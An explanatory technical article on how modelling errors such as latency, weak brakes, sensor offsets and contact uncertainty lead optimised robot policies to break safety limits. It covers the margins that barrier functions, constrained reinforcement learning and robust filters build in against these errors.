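# How small modelling errors make robots break safety limits when their policies operate at the edge

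## Safety limits, margins and the ways a real robot differs from its model

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and is gradually adjusted towards those that lead to higher numerical reward. Most of this training happens in a simulator, where an arm can hit a wall a million times without damaging any hardware. The finished policy then runs on a physical robot that differs slightly from the simulated one and has limits on its joint angles, speeds, torques and contact forces.

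Those differences matter more when a policy operates close to the limits. Optimised policies tend to do so, because keeping further away usually takes more time or earns less reward. A discrepancy of a centimetre or a few hundredths of a second can then make the robot break a limit it never broke in simulation. The known remedies amount to leaving some room in advance, and the practical question is how much.

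### An arm and a wall

A safety constraint is a limit the robot must respect. For a robot arm that moves its gripper straight towards a wall and must not touch it, the constraint is that the gripper's distance to the wall stays above zero. The safe set contains all states (positions and speeds together) in which every safety constraint holds. The safety margin is the distance between where the robot operates and where a constraint breaks, so a gripper that stops 3 cm short of the wall has a margin of 3 cm. For other constraints, the unit might be degrees or newtons. A few centimetres can matter a great deal. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a walking robot that falls if its foot misses a stepping stone by that much.

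A gripper 1 cm from the wall and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s has not touched anything yet, but if its motors can slow it by at most 5 m/s², it needs 2.5 cm to stop and can't avoid a collision. This is why Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, argue that a robot is not safe just because it satisfies the constraints at one instant. It needs a set of states that it can stay inside for all future time. For the arm, an engineer can get such a set by including the braking distance in the constraint, which excludes states where the arm can't stop in time.

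### Barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier function h gives each state a number: positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary, negative outside. Suppose for now that the arm can change its speed instantly. Then h can simply be the distance from gripper to wall. The standard requirement on the robot's motion is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer picks. For the arm this says that the approach speed may not exceed α times the remaining distance. With α = 2 per second, the gripper may move at 20 cm/s when it is 10 cm away, and at 2 cm/s when it is 1 cm away. Because the permitted speed shrinks along with the distance, the distance can at worst decay exponentially, as h(0)e^(−αt), and that never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues prove the general version: under mild conditions on h, any sufficiently smooth controller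 that satisfies the inequality keeps the robot in the safe set for good.

So α sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. A large α lets it approach fast and brake late, while a small α makes it slow down early and stay farther from the boundary.

A safety filter puts the inequality to work. It sits between the policy and the motors, takes the policy's command u_policy, and looks for the nearest command that satisfies the condition:

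minimise (u − u_policy)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

At a distance of 10 cm, the filter passes a 15 cm/s command unchanged but reduces a 30 cm/s command to 20 cm/s. It does this by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) notes that efficient solvers handle such problems in real time. The filter does not depend on how the policy works, which makes it attractive for large learned policies. Researchers now apply such filters to the output of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several examples.

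The filter computes dh/dt from equations of motion, so its safety guarantee depends on those equations being accurate. In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot that had to accelerate towards each commanded velocity, while their filter assumed it reached that velocity at once. The robot cleared its obstacles with α at 0.1 or 0.2 per second but broke the safety constraint at 0.5 and 1. They also proved that the robot stays safe if the velocity error decays exponentially at a rate faster than α and starts small enough relative to the initial distance.

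Ames and colleagues note that if an error pushes the robot out of the safe set, the same inequality drives it back, because dh/dt must be positive when h is negative. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) adds conditions under which a disturbed robot stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one. Briefly exceeding a speed limit may do no harm if the limit has some slack built in, but a robot that crosses the limit at the wall will have hit the wall before it returns.

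### Training under a cost budget

Reinforcement learning researchers more often handle safety during training, with a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The constrained version adds a cost c alongside the reward (say, 1 for every time step in which the gripper touches the wall) and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward subject to

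E[Σ c] ≤ d

where E denotes the average over many episodes and d is a budget.

The budget limits violations only on average, so it does not forbid any single one. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a budget of 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, well within the budget, even though one episode in ten incurs four times the budget. Within a single episode, low early costs may also offset high later ones (*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

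Tetteh and Fleming then tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of episodes used between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine algorithm-and-task pairings they report, the mean was also over budget, so averaging explains only part of the excess. In the ninth, an algorithm called CPO averaged 19 against the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and it earned little reward.

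In theory, an average-cost budget of zero would prevent every violation, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if each one is zero. In practice, the learning algorithms meet their budgets only approximately, and they do so in the simulator. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys a stricter formulation in which the constraint must hold at every step. This solves the problem with averaging, but the results still depend on the simulator.

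### Four sources of error

The most familiar source of modelling error is sim-to-real mismatch, where the simulator has the wrong mass or friction, or a motor that performs better than the real one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these mismatches at length. Most simulators let a motor produce its torque instantly, whereas real motors lag, and gears have play in them. Hardly anyone models batteries, whose voltage drops under load. The maximum torque therefore falls just when the robot accelerates or brakes hard, which reduces its actuation authority, the corrective action that the motors can still supply. If the arm's motors manage 4 m/s² of braking where the model has 5, stopping from 0.5 m/s takes 3.1 cm instead of 2.5 cm. The paper also warns that policies can score well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies. Training then favours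 behaviour that depends on the mismatch, so the policy is unlikely to avoid it by chance.

A common countermeasure is domain randomization, which trains one policy across many simulators with varied physical parameters, in the hope that the real robot falls within their range. But Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) note in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* that a policy that must cope with every variant cannot make full use of any one of them.

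Tracking error is the difference between the motion commanded and the motion carried out. Yamamori and colleagues had a real seven-joint arm trace a figure of eight and compared its path with the simulated one, so their measure includes both tracking error and model mismatch. With the same policy throughout, the gripper strayed from the simulated path by an average of 37 mm with the factory motor controller, 4.7 mm with a hand-tuned controller and 1.3 mm with their best design. They built the arm themselves, with high gear ratios, and expect a larger gap on it than on commercial hardware, so 37 mm is probably near the high end. Still, a planned clearance of 2 cm would give little protection with that controller.

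Latency is the time between an event and the robot's physical response to it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, took it apart on a physical robot by filming a displayed clock and a marker on the moving arm:

| Stage | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| Image capture to camera timestamp | 17.7 ms |
| Camera timestamp to computer | 32.8 ms |
| Model inference | 61.6 ms |
| Command to physical motion | 15.3 ms |

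These delays add up to about 127 ms, before any allowance for preprocessing, network transfer or queueing. A gripper approaching at 20 cm/s travels 2.5 cm in that time. Wu and colleagues cut inference time to 22 ms, but the total is still 88 ms, or 1.8 cm of travel, because a faster model doesn't shorten the camera and motor delays. Policies can also be sensitive to delay. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real arm ran smoothly with about 40 ms of total latency, but raising the inference time alone from 5 ms to 60 ms made the motion jittery and substantially reduced performance.

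Contact uncertainty arises when the arm has to touch the wall, for instance to wipe it while pressing with no more than 20 N. In a common model, used in *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly* (2023), the contact force is the stiffness times the depth to which the robot presses in. If the wall is 1 mm closer than expected, this adds 10 N on a padded wall with a stiffness of 10 N per millimetre, and 100 N, five times the limit, on a hard wall with a stiffness of 100 N per millimetre. In the robot tests of *Model Predictive Impedance Control with Gaussian Processes for Human and Environment Interaction* (2022), a compliant controller without extra force constraints produced higher forces on surfaces with less certain positions, and it bounced off stiff surfaces. Careful measurement does not fully remove the uncertainty. *Validating Robotics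 Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) compared simulators with recordings of a tossed cube and found that the friction value that best reproduced the motion was not necessarily close to the measured one.

### Errors that always push the same way

An error is systematic if it has the same direction every time, rather than scattering randomly around zero. Yamamori and colleagues blame friction for a systematic offset in their real robot arm under the simpler controllers. By contrast, *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026) reports that the tracking error on a real arm oscillated around zero.

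Systematic and random errors need different remedies. Once engineers have measured a systematic error, they can correct most of it. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) corrects for latency by playing one joint trajectory on a real robot hand and in simulation, finding the time shift that best aligns the two, and building that delay into the simulator. Engineers can't subtract a random error in advance, so they need a margin as wide as its plausible spread. Random errors can also be harder to catch in testing. An uncorrected offset large enough to break a constraint will probably do so on the first day, while a rare random excursion may not show up in weeks of trials.

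Many real errors are partly systematic and partly random. Wu and colleagues measured the delay in the robot's joint readings at 26.4 ± 6.2 ms, which is a fixed lag plus jitter. Friction may be constant in one arm but vary between arms from the same production line, so it is a systematic error for the owner of one arm and a random error for the manufacturer.

### Two places to put a margin

An engineer who expects such errors can tighten the constraint or the filter's condition. Tightening the constraint means planning, training or filtering as if the wall stood, for example, 2 cm nearer, and this 2 cm is called the back-off. *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) constructs barrier functions for a constraint that already includes a back-off.

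Tightening the condition leaves the wall where it is but restricts the robot's motion more. For example, the filter might lower the permitted approach speed by 4 cm/s at every distance, to allow for an arm that sometimes moves faster than its command. Control theorists call this a robust barrier condition. Schoellig and colleagues make the same distinction between families of filters. Robust barrier functions account for uncertainty in the barrier condition, whereas predictive safety filters tighten the constraints. Predictive filters check for a safe backup trajectory several steps ahead before they accept a command.

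In the simplest case, adding a term to the filter's condition has the same effect as backing off from the limit by a fixed distance. With α = 2, a permitted speed of 2 × distance − 4 is the same rule as 2 × (distance − 2), and the gripper comes to rest 2 cm from the wall either way. The two methods differ when the error varies. If the arm overshoots its commanded speed only when it moves fast, a term in the condition can grow and shrink with the speed, while a fixed back-off has to cover the worst case everywhere. However, a back-off also works without a filter.

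### Proofs, simulations and machines

A single paper may contain more than one kind of evidence about margins. Molnar and colleagues, for example, prove a theorem, simulate a Segway, and test obstacle avoidance on a real drone and a real four-legged robot.

A proof covers every state and disturbance within its assumptions, including cases that no one would think to test. It cannot show that a given robot meets those assumptions, and the one most likely to fail is usually the assumed bound on the error. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the error, so they know it exactly and can repeat a run thousands of times to see how violations depend on the margin, but the simulation leaves out any errors that nobody thought of.

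Hardware experiments include those errors, but generally have few trials. Yamamori and colleagues ran five per controller, which is enough to distinguish 37 mm from 1.3 mm but far too few to assess rare violations. At the usual 95% confidence level, five runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 45%, and a hundred with a rate of about 3%. Industrial robots offer a longer record, along with the margins that standards and manufacturers require. Those margins also have to cover worn brakes and people who stumble, so a required distance is not an estimate of model error alone.

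## Why an optimised policy keeps no slack, and how an error becomes a violation

Suppose the arm has to carry parts 1 m and may not move faster than 0.5 m/s. Leaving aside acceleration and braking, the fastest permitted trip takes 2 s, at exactly 0.5 m/s. An engineer who wants some slack can cap the speed at 0.45 m/s, but then each trip takes 2.22 s. If the training objective rewards only short trips, the best permitted policy moves the arm at 0.5 m/s and leaves no slack.

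### The price of margin

The general argument uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as an exchange rate between reward and constraint. Write R for a policy's expected reward, C for its expected cost and d for the budget. Instead of maximising R subject to C ≤ d, one can solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies: R − λ(C − d)

Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms do this quite literally, by alternating between improving the policy and adjusting λ. At an exact solution,

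λ(d − C) = 0

which mathematicians call complementary slackness. Either the policy spends its whole budget or λ is zero. The multiplier is also a price: it gives the reward that the best policy would gain per unit of extra budget. In the carrying example it is 1/0.5² = 4 seconds per m/s, so each 0.01 m/s of margin adds about 0.04 s to a trip. An optimal policy therefore keeps slack only where slack costs nothing.

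The reward lost by keeping slack has both a lower and an upper bound. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses complementary slackness to show that a policy with slack m gets at least λm less reward than the optimum. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) shows that tightening the constraint by a small δ lowers the optimal reward by at most a fixed multiple of δ, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack. The multiple grows as that available slack shrinks.

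Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but they do get closer to it. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the cost of each episode on simulated control tasks. With their method, the cost became steadier and moved closer to the threshold as training went on.

A limit that applies at every instant, like the wall, has a separate multiplier for each instant. The fastest way to bring the gripper to rest at the wall is to accelerate with full torque, move at the speed limit, brake with full torque and stop at zero distance from it. At every moment of that motion, at least one limit binds.

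### When the optimum stays away from the limit

Many constraints don't bind. If the motors can supply 30 Nm and the fastest trip under the speed limit needs only 12 Nm, the torque constraint has a multiplier of zero and the remaining 18 Nm is unused margin. How often a policy operates near its limits therefore depends on the task. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports that policies did so in at most 3% of steps on simulated quadrotors, but in 69% and 99% of steps on two simulated running robots with a speed limit. The loss of return from enforcing the limits varied accordingly. On the second running robot, training that ignored the limit earned a return of about 10,200, compared with 2,700 with the filter. For stabilising a quadrotor in three dimensions, the two returns were practically equal.

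The optimum can also stay away from a binding limit if the objective contains a penalty that grows as the limit gets closer. For example, if the arm loses one point for every centimetre between its stopping place and the wall, plus a penalty of 4/x points at a distance of x cm, the best stopping distance is 2 cm. With a penalty of 1/x, it is 1 cm. The margin depends on the coefficient somebody picked for the penalty, not on the size of the model error.

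Planners can optimise for margin more directly. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that ranks constraints by priority. Among plans that satisfy all of them, it favours those with the most room on the lowest-ranked constraint. In a simulated pushing task with two constraints, violations of the workspace boundary fell from 41% to 21% when the planner applied this rule in all 30 rounds of optimisation instead of none. The final position error rose from 15 to 27 pixels, so here too greater safety reduced task performance.

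### A filter does not restore the slack

The safety filter also solves a constrained problem, so complementary slackness applies to it too. The filter either passes the command unchanged or brings dh/dt to exactly −αh. If the policy keeps commanding motion towards the wall from 10 cm away, with α = 2 per second, the gripper is 14 mm from the wall after one second, 1.8 mm after two and 0.25 mm after three, by which time almost any error is larger than the distance left.

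Suppose an offset in the arm's speed sensor makes the arm always move 1 cm/s faster towards the wall than commanded. Then dh/dt = −2h − 1, with h in centimetres, and the gripper hits the wall after 1.5 seconds.

In Kushwaha and Biron's filter, which works in discrete steps, the next value of h must be at least (1 − η) times the current one, where η plays the role of α. They state that this requirement still holds despite a prediction error if and only if the error is no larger than the filter's built-in margin plus the surplus, the amount by which the executed command exceeds the filter's minimum. When a filter without a margin has just corrected a command, both the margin and the surplus are zero, so any error in the wrong direction breaks the requirement. The robot is still safe as long as h stays positive.

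Subtracting a penalty from a policy's reward each time the filter corrects it can discourage the policy from relying on the filter. On the quadrotor tasks, Kushwaha and Biron found that policies trained this way were nearly safe even with the filter switched off, averaging at most 2.1% unsafe episodes in any task.

### Adding up the errors at the wall

An edge-seeking policy brakes at the last possible moment. For a gripper moving at speed v = 0.5 m/s, with brakes that the model rates at 5 m/s², that moment comes 25 mm from the wall. Now add four errors, all in the dangerous direction:

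- The arm responds 50 ms later than the model predicts. It covers 0.5 × 0.05 = 25 mm in that time.
- The brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, which lengthens the stopping distance, v²/(2a), by 6.25 mm.
- The distance sensor reads 10 mm too far.
- The controller lets the gripper stray 5 mm beyond its commanded path.

In the worst case these add up to 46.25 mm, so the arm needs to start braking 71.25 mm from the wall instead of 25 mm. The latency term grows in proportion to speed, and the braking term grows with the square of speed. The other two are constant here, though real tracking error often grows with speed too.

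| Error | 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency of 50 ms | 12.5 mm | 25 mm | 50 mm |
| Weak brakes | 1.6 mm | 6.25 mm | 25 mm |
| Sensor | 10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Tracking | 5 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| Sum | 29.1 mm | 46.25 mm | 90 mm |

This sum should include only latency that the model leaves out, because a policy trained with a delay can brake earlier to compensate. If the model left out all 127 ms that *Toward Real-Time VLAs* measured, the latency term at 0.5 m/s would be 63.5 mm.

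Even a small overrun can cause a fast collision. If the weak brakes are the only error, the arm needs just 6.25 mm more room to stop, yet it hits the wall at 0.22 m/s, nearly half its original speed. If the latency is the only error, the arm reaches the wall before it starts braking and hits it at the full 0.5 m/s.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues simulated a body with momentum that started 1.6 length units from a forbidden disk, using a planner with an exact model. When the starting speed gave a stopping distance of 0.82, the planner steered around the disk with a clearance of 0.14. When a higher speed raised the stopping distance to 1.67, only 4% more than the starting distance, the body cut into the disk by 0.16, and at a stopping distance of 3.75 it cut in by 1.32. A robot that starts slightly too fast has no safe plan left, and if an error led to that speed, no later correction can prevent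 the violation.

### Random error

The sum above treats each error as fixed. If the stopping position instead follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on its target, the probability of a violation depends on the margin measured in standard deviations. A policy aimed exactly at the limit violates it half the time. The probability falls to 16% with a margin of one standard deviation, 2.3% with two and 0.13% with three.

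With a margin of 46.25 mm, the arm therefore never touches the wall if the sensor and tracking figures of 10 mm and 5 mm are hard bounds. But they might be the standard deviations of two independent Gaussian errors, with the latency and the brakes still fixed. The combined standard deviation is then √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 mm, so the 15 mm set aside for these two errors covers 1.34 standard deviations, and the arm hits the wall in about 9% of stops. Reducing that to 2.3% requires 22.4 mm for the two errors, which raises the total margin to 53.6 mm.

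### From one step to a whole episode

A robot at the boundary can break the constraint at every step. If each step carries a violation probability of 0.1% and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Only steps near the boundary count here. With the same 0.1% chance per step, a robot that spends 3% of an episode's steps near the boundary has a violation in about 3% of episodes.

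To bring the 63% down to 1%, the engineer needs a per-step probability of about 0.001%. If the error is Gaussian, this takes a margin of 4.3 standard deviations instead of 3.1, or 48 mm instead of 35 mm for the sensor and tracking errors above. The increase is small, but it assumes that the error follows the Gaussian curve out to one event in 100,000, and few robot experiments run long enough to check that.

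Real errors usually persist from one step to the next. A payload that is heavier than expected stays heavy, and a miscalibrated camera stays miscalibrated for hours. If each error lasts about 50 steps, an episode of 1,000 steps contains roughly 20 independent draws, and the probability that the episode includes a violation falls to about 2%. If one error lasts for the whole episode, the probability is 0.1%, but when a violation occurs, the robot presses against the wall from beginning to end. The average is one violating step per episode in all of these cases, so longer-lasting errors concentrate the violations in fewer episodes, with more violating steps in each.

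The union bound, a standard way to avoid assumptions about correlation, adds up the probabilities of failure at each step. Kushwaha and Biron found it useless for their filter because it required such high reliability at each step that their calibration data could not support any finite margin. They tested whole episodes instead. A controller passes if at most 8 of 300 fresh episodes are unsafe, and one whose true rate of unsafe episodes exceeds 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The steps within an episode may be correlated in any way, as long as the episodes are independent.

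### Why optimisers find the errors

The calculations so far are too optimistic for an optimised policy, because they are based on an error distribution that does not depend on the choice of action.

Suppose the arm can choose between one slow, safe motion and ten fast ones, each of which would overshoot into the wall by 10 mm. The model's predictions of clearance are right on average, with independent Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 10 mm. Each fast motion therefore has a 16% chance of being wrongly predicted safe. The optimiser picks the fastest motion that is predicted to be safe, so the arm hits the wall if the model makes this mistake for at least one of the ten. The probability of that is 82%, even though the model is unbiased.

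*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for a driving planner that scores each candidate manoeuvre with a learned model and picks the highest score. Suppose the model is right on average for every fixed candidate. The chosen candidate's predicted score is at least as high as the predicted score of the truly best candidate, which on average equals that candidate's true score. On average, the planner therefore overestimates its choice by at least the true value it loses by choosing wrongly. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The score includes a penalty for predicted collisions, so a candidate can look too good because the model underestimates its danger.

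The same thing happens to cost estimates in safe reinforcement learning, except that the error is downwards. When a policy exceeds its budget, training moves it towards actions with low estimated cost, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates in two standard algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 simulated episodes, and found consistent underestimation in several environments. Wu, Tang and colleagues found the same bias in a third algorithm, which also satisfied its constraints poorly. Each low estimate is also used to train the estimates for earlier states, so the error can build up. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) still names biased cost estimates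 as a source of violations.

These measurements concern errors in learned estimates within a single simulator. An error in the simulator itself is harder to remove because it is the same in every run, so further training does not average it out. Even training across many simulators may leave the average cost across them below the real cost (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025, *SPiDR*). Good average accuracy does not prevent the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an accurate, calibrated model predicts a large benefit from the optimised decision, but the true benefit is zero because the optimum lies where data are sparse. Robots probably have this problem near their limits. Qu and colleagues note that logs of competent driving contain few failures, so a model trained on them has little data on what happens just before a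 crash.

Noise can also make an optimiser too cautious. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues added random noise to the distances their planner used to check safety, it never reached the goal. This is probably because the planner scores each plan by its worst step, and noise on every step makes most plans look worse than they are. When they kept the distances exact and instead put an 80% speed error into the planner's motion model, the planner reached the goal but broke constraints in three of five runs.

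### A bound for solutions tuned on samples

For one class of problems, there is a theorem on how far to trust an optimised solution, and a small example shows most of the idea. An engineer records 99 stops of the arm, then sets the latest braking point at which none of them would have hit the wall. If all 100 stops, including the next one, are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the longest, so the next stop has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the wall.

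Here the engineer tunes one number. The scenario approach extends the argument to d numbers tuned against N randomly sampled constraints. In a convex problem, at most d of the sampled constraints hold the solution in place, in the sense that removing one of them would change it. The symmetry argument then gives an average violation probability of at most d/(N + 1). Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, go further. Let V be the probability that the optimised solution violates a freshly drawn constraint. They prove that

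P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. For problems in which exactly d constraints always hold the solution in place, this is an equality, so no better bound can cover every convex problem.

An engineer who tunes ten numbers needs 2,942 sampled constraints to be 99.999% certain that V is at most 1%. A policy fixed before the test corresponds to d = 1 and would need to pass only 1,146. The engineer needs the extra samples because the same samples are used to both tune and test the policy.

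The theorem assumes that every sampled constraint allows a convex region, that the samples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the problem always has a solution with some room around it. The solution should also be unique, which a tie-breaking rule can ensure. Neural network policies violate the convexity assumption. They also have far too many parameters. Once d exceeds N, the right-hand side equals 1 and the bound gives no information.

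*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) gives a version for nonconvex problems that replaces d with the size of the smallest group of samples that yields the same solution. Finding that group may require removing samples one by one and solving the problem again each time, which would mean thousands of training runs for a policy trained on thousands of simulators.

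*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (Lauer, 2023) studies solutions that must satisfy each sampled constraint with a margin γ. In its example, a point must stay inside a circle, but the optimiser is given only five random tangent lines as constraints. A point that satisfies all five can still violate 20% of the other tangents, but with a suitable margin it violates none. Lauer's general bound covers nonconvex problems and does not depend directly on the number of variables. One of its terms is proportional to 1/γ, so that term shrinks as the margin widens.

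All of these bounds assume that the real robot's errors come from the distribution that supplied the samples. If none of the simulators models the battery, adding more simulators will not account for the weaker braking it causes.

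## Theory of barrier functions with a built-in margin

Suppose a safety filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −αh according to its model, but on the real robot dh/dt can be lower than predicted by up to δ. The robot then satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ

To see how far it can stray, define z = h + δ/α. Because δ/α is constant, z changes at the same rate as h, and the inequality becomes dz/dt ≥ −αz. That is the ordinary barrier condition for z, so z can at worst decay exponentially towards zero, which gives

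h(t) ≥ −δ/α + (h(0) + δ/α)e^(−αt)

A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore never falls below h = −δ/α. One that starts lower climbs back towards that level.

For a joint with a speed limit of 2 rad/s, let h be 2 minus the joint's speed. If a payload missing from the model can make the joint accelerate 2 rad/s² faster than commanded, and α is 20 per second, the joint can exceed its limit by up to 2/20 = 0.1 rad/s.

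An engineer who knows δ can add it to the condition. The filter then enforces dh/dt ≥ −αh + δ in the model, so the real robot still satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh. This is the simplest robust barrier condition. It prevents a possible violation of 0.1 rad/s, but it also limits the joint to 1.9 rad/s even when no error occurs.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* shows that a robot needs no margin to stay in the safe set if its modelling errors are small and vanish at the set's boundary. For instance, if the arm always moves 10% faster than commanded, its excess speed shrinks along with the commanded speed as it nears the wall. The distance then decays as e^(−1.1αt) instead of e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

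### The cost of a larger α

Raising α to 100 per second would reduce the joint's maximum excess over the limit to 0.02 rad/s, but the filter would also intervene later. If the policy commands an acceleration of 10 rad/s², a filter with α = 20 starts to reduce it when the joint is 0.5 rad/s below the limit, while one with α = 100 starts at 0.1 rad/s below.

With a position limit, a large α also demands harder braking. A gripper approaching the wall at speed v meets the filter at a distance of v/α, and it must then decelerate at αv to keep to the permitted speed. For v = 0.5 m/s and a speed error of up to 1 cm/s, this gives:

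| α (per second) | Filter steps in at | Braking required | Possible overrun, δ/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 cm | 1 m/s² | 5 mm |
| 10 | 5 cm | 5 m/s² | 1 mm |
| 20 | 2.5 cm | 10 m/s² | 0.5 mm |

Brakes rated at 5 m/s² can't provide the deceleration required in the last row. If they actually achieve only 4 m/s², α must not exceed 8. Building the braking distance into h removes this limit on α, but the filter then requires full braking at the boundary, which leaves no braking capacity for correcting errors.

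### Input-to-state safety

The bound δ/α assumes that the error in dh/dt has the same limit in every state. Often it doesn't, because the effect of a wrong command depends on what the robot is doing. Control theorists therefore write the motion as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(u + d)

where x is the state, u the command and d an error added to the command. The rate of change of h is then

dh/dt = L_f h + L_g h · (u + d)

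Here L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no command, and L_g h measures how strongly the command affects dh/dt. From here on, δ bounds the size of the error d, so the error can lower dh/dt by up to ‖L_g h‖δ.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gives an example in which an error in the command breaks a safety limit. A number x must stay at or below 2, and it changes at the rate −x + x²u. With u = 0, x decays towards zero, so the constraint holds. But if an error adds a constant 1 to the command, a system that starts at x = 2 grows without limit, because the effect of the error grows as x² while the restoring term grows only as x. An ordinary barrier condition does not protect against this error. With the command u = −x², x stays at or below 2.25 for any error of size up to 1.

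The general remedy is to ask for more wherever the command has more influence:

L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε

where ε is a positive number that the engineer picks. With y short for ‖L_g h‖, the real robot then satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh + y²/ε − yδ

The last two terms form an incomplete square. Adding and subtracting εδ²/4 completes it:

y²/ε − yδ = (y/√ε − √ε·δ/2)² − εδ²/4 ≥ −εδ²/4

So dh/dt ≥ −αh − εδ²/4. This has the same form as the inequality at the start, with εδ²/4 in place of δ, and a robot that starts in the safe set satisfies

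h ≥ −εδ²/(4α)

Input-to-state safety means that a bounded error can push the robot out of the safe set only by a computable amount, which shrinks to zero as the error does. The filter doesn't require the error bound δ, which engineers need only to calculate how large a violation could be.

For the joint, L_g h = −1. With ε = 1, the filter requires an extra 1 rad/s², and the bound on the violation is 0.05 rad/s, half its value without the term. With ε = 0.5, the filter requires an extra 2 rad/s². This covers the whole error, so the speed limit holds, but the formula still gives a bound of 0.025 rad/s because the proof drops a squared term. The formula is exact only where ‖L_g h‖ equals εδ/2 and overstates the possible violation elsewhere.

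The proof also assumes that the error enters the system at the same point as the command, as when a motor delivers the wrong torque. It therefore does not cover a wall that moves. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) extends the approach to errors that enter elsewhere.

### Concentrating the margin near the boundary

A small constant ε gives a tight bound, but the extra term then acts everywhere, including states where the robot is in no danger. The remedy in Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, is to let ε grow with h:

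ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh)

The extra term is ‖L_g h‖²/ε₀ at the boundary and decays exponentially further inside the safe set. Completing the square works as before, except that ε now depends on h, so the guarantee becomes h ≥ −ε(h)δ²/(4α). The proof requires that ε not decrease as h grows, which means the margin must not get weaker as the robot approaches the boundary.

In their example, this method moves the system's resting point much less than a constant ε does. The undisturbed system settles at h = 1, α is 1 per second, and the disturbance has a size of at most 3. With a constant ε of 0.1, the violation is at most 0.225, but the added term moves the undisturbed resting point from h = 1 to h = 11. With ε₀ = e^(−2) and λ = 2, the equations give a slightly better bound, about 0.20, and a resting point of about 1.43. These figures apply when the controller always adds the extra term to its command.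 A filter that corrects only commands that would break the condition interferes less. Alan and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated truck. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses input-to-state safety on a simulated humanoid with links 20% heavier than in its model.

### Errors in the measured state

So far the filter has known the robot's state exactly. If it works from an estimate instead, it may compute the wrong h, the wrong L_f h and the wrong L_g h. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume a known bound e on the distance between the estimated and the true state. They also assume Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a quantity can change per unit of change in the state. Their condition, evaluated at the estimate, is

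L_f h + L_g h · u − e(ℓ_f + ℓ_α + ℓ_g‖u‖) ≥ −αh

where ℓ_f, ℓ_α and ℓ_g are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, αh and L_g h. The extra term grows in proportion to the estimation error. It also grows with the size of the command, because a large command multiplies any mistake about which way the command pushes.

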